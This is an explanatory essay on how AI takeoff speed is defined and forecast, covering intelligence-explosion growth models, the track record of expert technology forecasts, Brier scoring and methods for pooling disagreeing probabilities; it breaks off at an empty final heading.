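# Estimating AI takeoff speed from expert judgement and forecaster disagreement

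## What takeoff speed means and why it has to be judged

AI takeoff speed is the pace at which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from modest effects on the economy to dramatic ones. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every estimate of how long one would take rests on judgement, whether someone states it as a probability or feeds it into a model as an assumption. Informed people's estimates run from months to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the vocabulary. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives Bostrom's bands as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Most of today's disagreement is about takeoffs in the moderate band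 or slightly slower.

Takeoff speed matters because institutions take time to respond. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could respond several times during a ten-year takeoff, but not at all during an eight-month one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that the speed-up would be uneven. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally well, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it one person at a time. Such mismatches matter more in a shorter takeoff. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace with each other because both are digital.

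### The measures

The oldest measure is the time from AGI to superintelligence. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. The estimated dates for both depend on how the terms are defined. *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an older essay on the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the platform's users gave median intervals of 13.5 and 7.15 months on two direct questions. Yet their median dates for an easier and a harder version of AGI were fifteen years apart, and the superintelligence in the interval questions was harder to reach than either version.

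Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses an earlier starting point. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily take over 20% of the cognitive work people do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020, to when AI could take over all of it. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority, whether or not they have done so. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI. At the 20% mark, such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that goes to labour in a $100 trillion economy. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary place to start. AI might reach 5% through a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, and by 50% the transformation might already be well under way.

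Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed judging takeoff speed by world output alone. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%; the world economy has recently grown about 3% a year. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by one at least a quarter as fast, and found two, both before 3000 BC, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

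A small difference in growth rates can change the result of this test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 100, because a year later AI output is 300 and the total has risen from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1.2. The total therefore rose from 101.2 to 200 over those four years, just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the total nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow, although living in the two worlds would not be very different.

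Other researchers ask how fast progress will be, without specifying an endpoint. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey, asked AI researchers whether technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for a similar pace, a century of technological progress in under a decade. "Technology" here includes medicine, energy and everything else that depends on laboratories or factories. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked forecasters the narrower question of whether progress in AI alone could become three times faster. METR measured progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new result. A model trained with twice the computing power, on algorithms twice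 as efficient, is a fourfold gain. By this measure, progress is three times faster if some two-year period brings as large a relative gain as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both expect superintelligence eight months after AGI. Ana thinks factories, regulators and customers will take fifteen years to absorb it, with world output growing 20% a year meanwhile. Ben thinks robots will immediately start building more robots, and that growth will jump from today's rate straight to a doubling of output within a single year. They agree on the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Ana predicts a slow takeoff on Christiano's test and Ben predicts a fast one. A survey of the two could show consensus or deep division, depending on which question it included.

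The word "slow" is confusing because many writers use it for smooth progress without sudden jumps. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a jumpy one.

### Feedback and bottlenecks

The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes him at length. The current version of the argument focuses on software, because an improved AI system can be put back to work on AI research almost immediately, while better chips require years of construction.

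A simple model from growth economics gives the condition for the loop to accelerate. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. The speed of progress is A^(1−β) × E^λ, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Once AI does all the research, E grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then comes sooner than the last if λ is larger than β, and takes longer if λ is smaller. Researchers usually quote the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is 1. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At such values, with no other obstacle, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

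*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration. With these values, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months in total. Chan and colleagues interpret that infinity as the point where the model breaks down, which seems right. The open question is how far real progress would follow the curve before something stopped it.

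People who expect a slow takeoff mostly accept that the loop exists but doubt that it can run freely. AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power, which does not automatically grow with the number of researchers. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and Chan and colleagues think it unclear whether they do. A training run can also take three months or more. Ord argues that if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, progress may still be extremely fast but can never become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain on each trip. Tasks that AI cannot do also limit the speedup. If AI finishes 90% of the research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole goes only ten times faster, a limit computer scientists know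 as Amdahl's law. Outside the AI companies, new technology has to diffuse through the economy, which can be slowed by clinical trials, supply chains, regulators and managers who resist change. This diffusion matters a great deal for Christiano's test but hardly at all for METR's.

### Why there is no track record

Forecasters can check weather predictions every day, but takeoff will happen at most once, and people may not agree on when it began. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures, which show that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised it only loosely, up from 1% in March. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone could date the start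 of takeoff from either development. Chan and colleagues do not, because they think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion.

More data may not settle how fast takeoff will be. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other an early plateau, and each could explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the plateau camp could see a sign of limited intelligence, while the other camp could blame software tools that would soon be fixed. If AI automated more research tasks, the plateau camp could reply that this was not acceleration and that AI was using up a limited supply of unusually well-defined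 tasks.

Even an observer who knew exactly what to look for might recognize acceleration too late. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random, but more often as capability rises. With their illustrative values, and if each improvement raises capability by 10%, their formula implies that an observer needs to see roughly 29 improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth at a 5% error level. By then, capability has risen about sixteenfold and, on average, two-thirds of the time to the explosion has passed. This assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement on the day it happens and knows in advance how strong the acceleration would be, whereas real observers see product launches and company statements. As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about the remaining time in the model shrinks in months but stays the same fraction of the time left.

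A forecast about 2035 can't be checked until 2035, so it is of little help to someone drafting rules in 2027, who has to decide how much to trust it before then.

### Deep uncertainty

An insurer with a million cars on its books faces ordinary risk. It cannot say who will crash, but it can calculate premiums because the process is stable and the records are long. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes a different situation, in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these problems is enough, and takeoff speed has all three. The dispute between feedback and bottlenecks is about the model, and the probabilities depend on which side is right. People also differ in how much delay to new medicines they would accept for a lower chance of losing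 control of AI.

People can still state a probability under deep uncertainty, but that probability depends on a contested choice of model. A second competent person can choose a different model and get a probability ten times as large without making an arithmetic error.

### Scoring forecasts, and who makes them

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event defined in advance. Unless that number is 0% or 100%, a single outcome cannot show the forecast to be wrong, but a collection of forecasts can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on.

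The usual mark for accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast probability, square the difference, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Take ten questions, of which seven turn out yes:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.25 |
| 70% on every question | 0.21 |
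| 95% on every question | 0.27 |
| 90% on the seven that happened, 10% on the three that did not | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always said 70% is perfectly calibrated and not very informative. The one who always said 95% did worse than a person who shrugged at everything, because the three confident misses cost 0.90 each. Shading a forecast does not pay, either: someone who truly believes in a probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q. (Some studies add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these figures.)

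If one forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.16. But events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so researchers cannot tell from a single result whether a forecaster was bad or unlucky. They can score the same people on other questions that resolve sooner, and hope that the skill carries over.

Four groups could make this judgement. AI researchers know the systems at first hand, but few have a record as forecasters. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and what slowed them. Specialist AI forecasters study trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and they overlap a good deal with the researchers. METR invited its "experts" for technical research experience in AI or for experience in forecasting AI progress, and one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. Superforecasters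 are people whose forecasts have proved unusually accurate. METR's had either finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or done very well on the public platform Good Judgment Open. But such records come mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics, which are very different from questions about machines that improve themselves.

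## How well experts have predicted earlier technologies

Nobody can score a takeoff forecast yet, but researchers have checked many older expert forecasts against what happened, including some made thirty years in advance.

### Political experts

The best-known of these checks covered predictions about politics and economics, not technology. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on these subjects to put numbers on their predictions. Participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). By 2003 Tetlock had followed 284 experts and analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000, presumably because it counts the three ratings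 on a question as one forecast.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his main finding was that experts were seriously overconfident. Specialists also struggled to predict better than experts from other fields, or than a rule that extrapolated base rates. The experts did easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject some reviewers' exaggerated claim that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Style of thinking mattered more than experience. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. This is a reason for caution about takeoff forecasts,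 which people often argue from a single model, though the result may not carry over because Tetlock's hedgehogs were predicting elections and growth rates.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked participants for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, though few people expected any skill at 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to particular borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). Specialists on borders scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, which is no real difference. As forecasts got longer, errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear proliferation. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly on a scale that had no step between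 0 and 10%.

A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or centrifuges, which specialists can look for. That may be why expertise helped there, though the study cannot show it. Expertise might also help predict other technologies with visible precursors. But Tetlock deliberately chose kinds of events that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, which gives forecasters a base rate that they don't have for AI takeoff.

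Psychologists have also repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast yearly risks add up over long periods. If an event has probability f in each year, independently of the other years, its probability over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so 3% a year comes to 53% over 25 years. Someone who gives almost the same probability for 10 years and for 25 may be making this mistake rather than expressing a view about timing.

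### Marking old technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. According to Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant around 85%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were right, a much higher share than in any other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in the cost and capability of computing, which were already established by 1967 and which a forecaster could extend.

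*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looks at the commercial success of 40 breakthroughs predicted by the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales about 10 to 15 years later.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported far higher accuracy in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including one novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, a split similar to the one Albright found. However, Fye and colleagues (2013), whom Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts more than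 ten years ahead succeeded.

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Fye and colleagues would count this as a miss because they required the event to fall within 30% of the forecast horizon, here nine years either side of 2020. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because a working system existed by 2020. Kott and Perconti's rule makes sense for an army deciding which research to fund, but a fifteen-year error is serious in forecasts of takeoff speed, where the disagreement is about how many years something will take.

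| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| *MIT Technology Review*'s 40 breakthroughs | 10–15 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| Long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon from the stated year | 14% |
| 81 military forecasts in Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |

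Kott and Perconti's selection of forecasts also raised the accuracy score. They dropped statements that were too vague to mark and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, so a forecaster could miss a decisive military technology and still get full marks. But they also turned cautious statements ("possible, if research goes well") into flat predictions, which may have made some forecasters look less accurate than they were.

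Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature to help Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judge how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. His report, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, mostly lists reasons why so little can be learned from past exercises. The most obvious is vague wording. A 1964 forecast put "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in the year 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else. Another 1964 forecast expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Anyone scoring such a forecast decades later has to choose a reading, and generous readings can make a poor record look good.

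Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. In 1972 one forecaster predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as stated but good by most standards. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few studies compared them with a simple baseline, which matters because a forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years.

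How accurate past forecasts seem also depends on which ones people remember. Muehlhauser observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that came true, while sceptics list ones that failed. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about life fifty years later, although Kott and Perconti knew of no systematic assessment of their accuracy. Newspapers have little reason to revisit essays from 1964 that were wrong.

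Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to get better evidence, but it helped only a little. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, carried it out and registered the plan in advance. Mullins (2018) treated every statement as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen, so a forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 became a forecast of when the population would reach that number. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

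### Wind and solar costs

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to check, because costs are numbers that analysts keep measuring. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading wind experts in 2015 about the levelized cost of wind power, the average cost per unit of electricity over a project's life (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). The experts gave a median estimate and a low estimate, which they thought had a 10% chance of being higher than the actual cost.

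Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared those answers with actual costs in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind, depending on the source. Both falls were far larger than the typical expert had expected even in the low-cost case. This doesn't prove bad calibration by itself, because costs should fall below a well-calibrated group's low-cost case one time in ten, and onshore and offshore wind are far from independent tests. Five years is also early to judge forecasts that run to 2050. The experts had been asked to leave out interest rates and materials prices, but allowing for these explains only a small part of the gap. Auctions had forced prices down, and turbines had grown faster than expected.

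The obvious alternative to asking experts is to extend a trend. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer, relates cost to cumulative production:

C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−w)

Here C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was X₀, and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Each doubling of production cuts the cost by the same percentage, the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−w). Three doublings reduce cost by 39% at a learning rate of 15%, and by 78% at a rate of 40%. Onshore wind had a long-run learning rate of 10–20%, but from 2014 to 2019 the rate was 35–46%, so the formula would have been about as far off as the experts. It would have done worse on offshore wind, because costs there had been rising since 2000 and extending the trend would have predicted further increases. The experts did foresee that offshore costs would start to fall, but not how sharply.

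When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020, the 140 experts predicted costs for 2050 that were about half those predicted in 2015. But they expected costs to fall from then on by nearly the same percentages as in the earlier survey, with an implied learning rate of 13% for onshore wind. That may be sensible if the previous five years were a one-off, but people who kept underestimating the same trend would also make predictions like these.

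Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical models. The models used only data from before various past dates, up to ten years back. Some used Wright's law, and others used a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year regardless of production volume. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general, because the technologies were few and their costs moved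 together during one unusual decade.

Forecasts made with formulas can at least show how uncertainty grows for later dates. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) forecast the cost of solar electricity from data up to 2009. Its central forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range is more than 25 times the bottom. Few experts would offer such a wide range. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that, in reviews of past forecasts, actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often.

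Forecasters' overconfidence has been more consistent than the direction of their errors. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many forecasts for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. Yet Clean Air Task Force's *Forecast with caution* (2023), written when offshore wind had become expensive, urges planners not to rely on a single optimistic projection. The long lists of predicted inventions were mostly too optimistic, with inventions arriving late or not at all. One possible reason for the difference is that a cost falls through thousands of small improvements, many of which can fail without stopping the decline, while a new system arrives only when every essential part works. If so, the direction of error in takeoff forecasts may depend on the measure used. Progress in effective compute resembles a cost curve, whereas AI that can do every cognitive task is more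 like an invention on Kahn and Wiener's list, because one missing skill can delay it.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

AI's pioneers made optimistic predictions. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. In more than a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

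Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. The clustering is still striking, but the collection probably leans towards early dates, because people who think human-level AI is centuries away seldom publish one. It also contains almost nothing about what would happen after human-level AI arrived. Forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 cover narrower questions and are much easier to score.

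### Fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction that might produce such power, in which a neutron would split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, which could split two more nuclei. He did not know which element would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

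Physicists now knew the mechanism but still disagreed about its importance. According to Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it might kill you. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

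By March 1939, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that a uranium nucleus releases extra neutrons when it splits. The dispute then moved to whether anyone could build a working device. Niels Bohr doubted that a country could separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb without turning itself into one huge factory. In December 1942, Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced a self-sustaining reaction, with each generation of neutrons about 0.06% larger than the last. The first bombs exploded in 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

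The argument over a nuclear chain reaction has the same form as the dispute over an intelligence explosion, because in both cases a feedback loop runs away only if a certain number is greater than 1. But physicists could measure the neutrons from a sample of uranium, and the results changed minds within weeks, while estimates of the returns to AI research come from messy historical data. The fact that a chain reaction proved possible also doesn't show that Fermi's 10% was a bad forecast. People who use fission as a model for AI chose it knowing how it turned out. Controlled fusion power also had distinguished advocates, and it has been slow to arrive.

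### Reference classes and sudden jumps

Forecasters can avoid picking a favourite example by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question, and counting how often the event occurred in it. Psychologists call this the outside view, and call reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* notes that the outside view tends to produce better predictions. It works best when people agree on the reference class, as insurers mostly do about drivers.

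In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts tried to estimate a base rate for abrupt technological progress by examining nearly forty trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record height had been rising by one metre a year, a new tower that added 120 metres would be a jump of roughly 120 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was more than 100 years, and robust if the data made the earlier trend clear.

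Researchers found ten events that caused large, robust jumps in technological trends, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and about half had a jump of some kind. But many of the trends cover centuries, and the average trend had only about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. Among trends that had jumped at least once, the chance was about twice that. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so an ordinary technology probably has fewer.

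This one study therefore gives a forecaster a starting estimate of a third, a half, 1% or 2%, depending on the reference class. Economic growth gives a different answer, since AI Impacts found no case of a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense in the last five thousand years. A jump above trend also differs from a fast takeoff, which could be smooth. Choosing a class requires judging what AI resembles, which is much of what the experts disagree about.

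### Which expertise helps

Wiser and colleagues checked which of the experts they surveyed in 2015 had forecast most accurately. On onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know the whole system and several regions of the world, rather than one component or one market. On offshore wind, a group picked in advance as leading experts did better. The kind of organisation they worked for made no difference. The more accurate experts had also left a wider gap between their median and low estimates.

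Knowing a subject well can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study of cancer research, experts generally did no better than trainees at predicting whether others could reproduce an experiment, and those who knew the experiment better were more overconfident. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health-technology forecasting, cites German and Austrian surveys in which the people who rated themselves most knowledgeable were the most optimistic.

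Feedback seems to matter a great deal to forecasting accuracy. Weather forecasters get it daily and are well calibrated, as *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* points out. Superforecasters also get frequent scores, though mostly on questions that last one to six months. Muehlhauser cites unpublished tournament data in which superforecasters still did substantially better than chance about a year before a question closed, while ordinary participants did not. That is encouraging, but most takeoff forecasts look much further ahead than a year. AI researchers get quick feedback on whether a training method works, but hardly any on how fast a whole field speeds up or how soon companies adopt its products. A group forecast can also weight each person's opinion by their score on test questions, provided those questions require the same skill.

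Another approach is to ask experts only about what they can judge. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts did poorly when asked for the future costs of new technologies, but they could reliably rate a design's complexity and how much customising each installation needed. Sievert and colleagues (2024) converted such ratings into learning rates using records of older technologies, and their projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. A takeoff forecaster could likewise ask AI researchers how long experiments take, or which tasks still need people. Converting the answers into a takeoff speed would be harder, because Sievert and colleagues had decades of cost records to calibrate against.

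## How to combine forecasts that disagree

Well-chosen experts still disagree about takeoff, and anyone who wants a single number from them needs a rule for pooling their forecasts, that is, for combining several into one. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a fast takeoff, on some agreed measure, at 1%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled forecast |
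|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pooling) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 29% |
| Median | The middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the log odds, then convert back | 17% |
| Extremized geometric mean of odds | Multiply the average log odds by 1.5, then convert back | 8% |

The log odds of a probability p are L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. For the five forecasts the values are −4.60, −2.94, −1.39, −0.41 and 1.39, and their average is −1.59. Converting back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) gives a pooled forecast of 17%. Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast further towards 0% or 100%, here by multiplying the average log odds of −1.59 by 1.5 before converting back.

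The rule used to combine forecasts can change which policy a government chooses. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $8 billion in a fast takeoff, it is worth buying at any probability above 12.5%. A government would reject it if it extremized the forecasts but buy it under any of the other rules. Survey organisers face the same choice of rule when they reduce thousands of answers from AI researchers to a headline figure.

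### Shared and private information

Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, suits someone who thinks one of the forecasters has the right model but has no idea which. Each of the five then has a one-in-five chance of having the right model, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 29%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this rule with the case of two experts who give 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, but the post argues that a listener who can't tell which expert to believe would do better to average the probabilities, which gives 5.5%.

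The rules also differ in how much one extreme forecast can change the result. If the most sceptical of the five forecasters changed from 1% to 0.01%, the mean would fall only from 29.2% to 29.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 17% to 7.5%. A forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero whatever the others thought. The median would stay at 20% in both cases. It would also stay at 20% if the two highest forecasts were 21% and 22% instead of 40% and 80%, so it protects against careless answers by discarding much of what people reported.

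The argument for log odds comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Evidence that is three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming triples the odds, whatever they were before, and so adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Suppose the five forecasters began with the same probability and each then found different evidence. Someone who saw all of it would add the five shifts in log odds together. But if the five had studied the same evidence and differed only through random errors in reading it, adding the shifts would count that evidence five times, and averaging the log odds would be about right.

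*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that when forecasters share a starting probability, geometric pooling can match what a Bayesian would conclude from learning everyone's opinion. Linear pooling can't do so except in trivial cases. For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. The result depends on a shared starting probability, but people who disagree about takeoff often start with different ones.

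Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold some evidence privately. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of three people who all forecast 75%, where the best group forecast is probably higher. If each started from even odds and has separate evidence, each person's evidence is worth 3 to 1, and together it is worth 27 to 1, or 96%. With n forecasters who start from even odds, multiplying the average log odds by 1 treats all the evidence as shared, and multiplying by n treats all of it as private. A factor of 1.5 for five people therefore treats most of it as shared. That seems reasonable for takeoff, since forecasters mostly read the same papers and look at the same graphs, although employees of AI companies may know things that outsiders don't.

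### Whether to extremize

Decent evidence suggests that extremizing helps on ordinary questions. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites a study in which it improved group forecasts of international events, and explains that simple averages tend to be underconfident. It also criticizes researchers for usually choosing the amount of extremizing ad hoc, to correct an average based on the wrong model of how people forecast.

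*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) compares pooled forecasts with those of a hypothetical forecaster who has everyone's information. Whenever the forecasters differ in how much they know, pushing the pooled forecast slightly towards the extreme is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. This result covers only small pushes, and the chance of improvement may be anywhere from slightly to well above 50%, so extremizing can still make the forecast worse on any given question. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), extremizing tends to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group as a whole. If one forecaster already has nearly all the relevant information, the others can add little.

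All of this assumes a known starting probability to push the average away from. The table used 50%, which is natural for a question such as which of two candidates will win, but few people would start there for an event with no precedent. Suppose the forecasters had all started at 5% before looking at any evidence specific to AI. Their average of 17% would then be higher than their starting point, and extremizing by the same factor of 1.5 would raise it to 29% instead of lowering it to 8%. If all their evidence were private, the correct combined forecast would be 0.04% if they had started at 50% and 98% if they had started at 5%.

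The organisers of a forecasting platform can estimate the starting point for extremizing from past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested this on data from Metaculus, using a factor based on a theoretical result by Eric Neyman. The post hesitantly recommends extremizing away from the historical rate at which questions resolved "yes", but only if that rate has been fairly stable. Takeoff has no such rate, and the base rates from AI Impacts' study of technological jumps alone range from 1% to 50%. The five-person average of 17% lies within that range, so it is unclear whether extremizing should raise or lower it, and the safest course is to leave it unchanged.

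### Averaging probabilities and averaging durations

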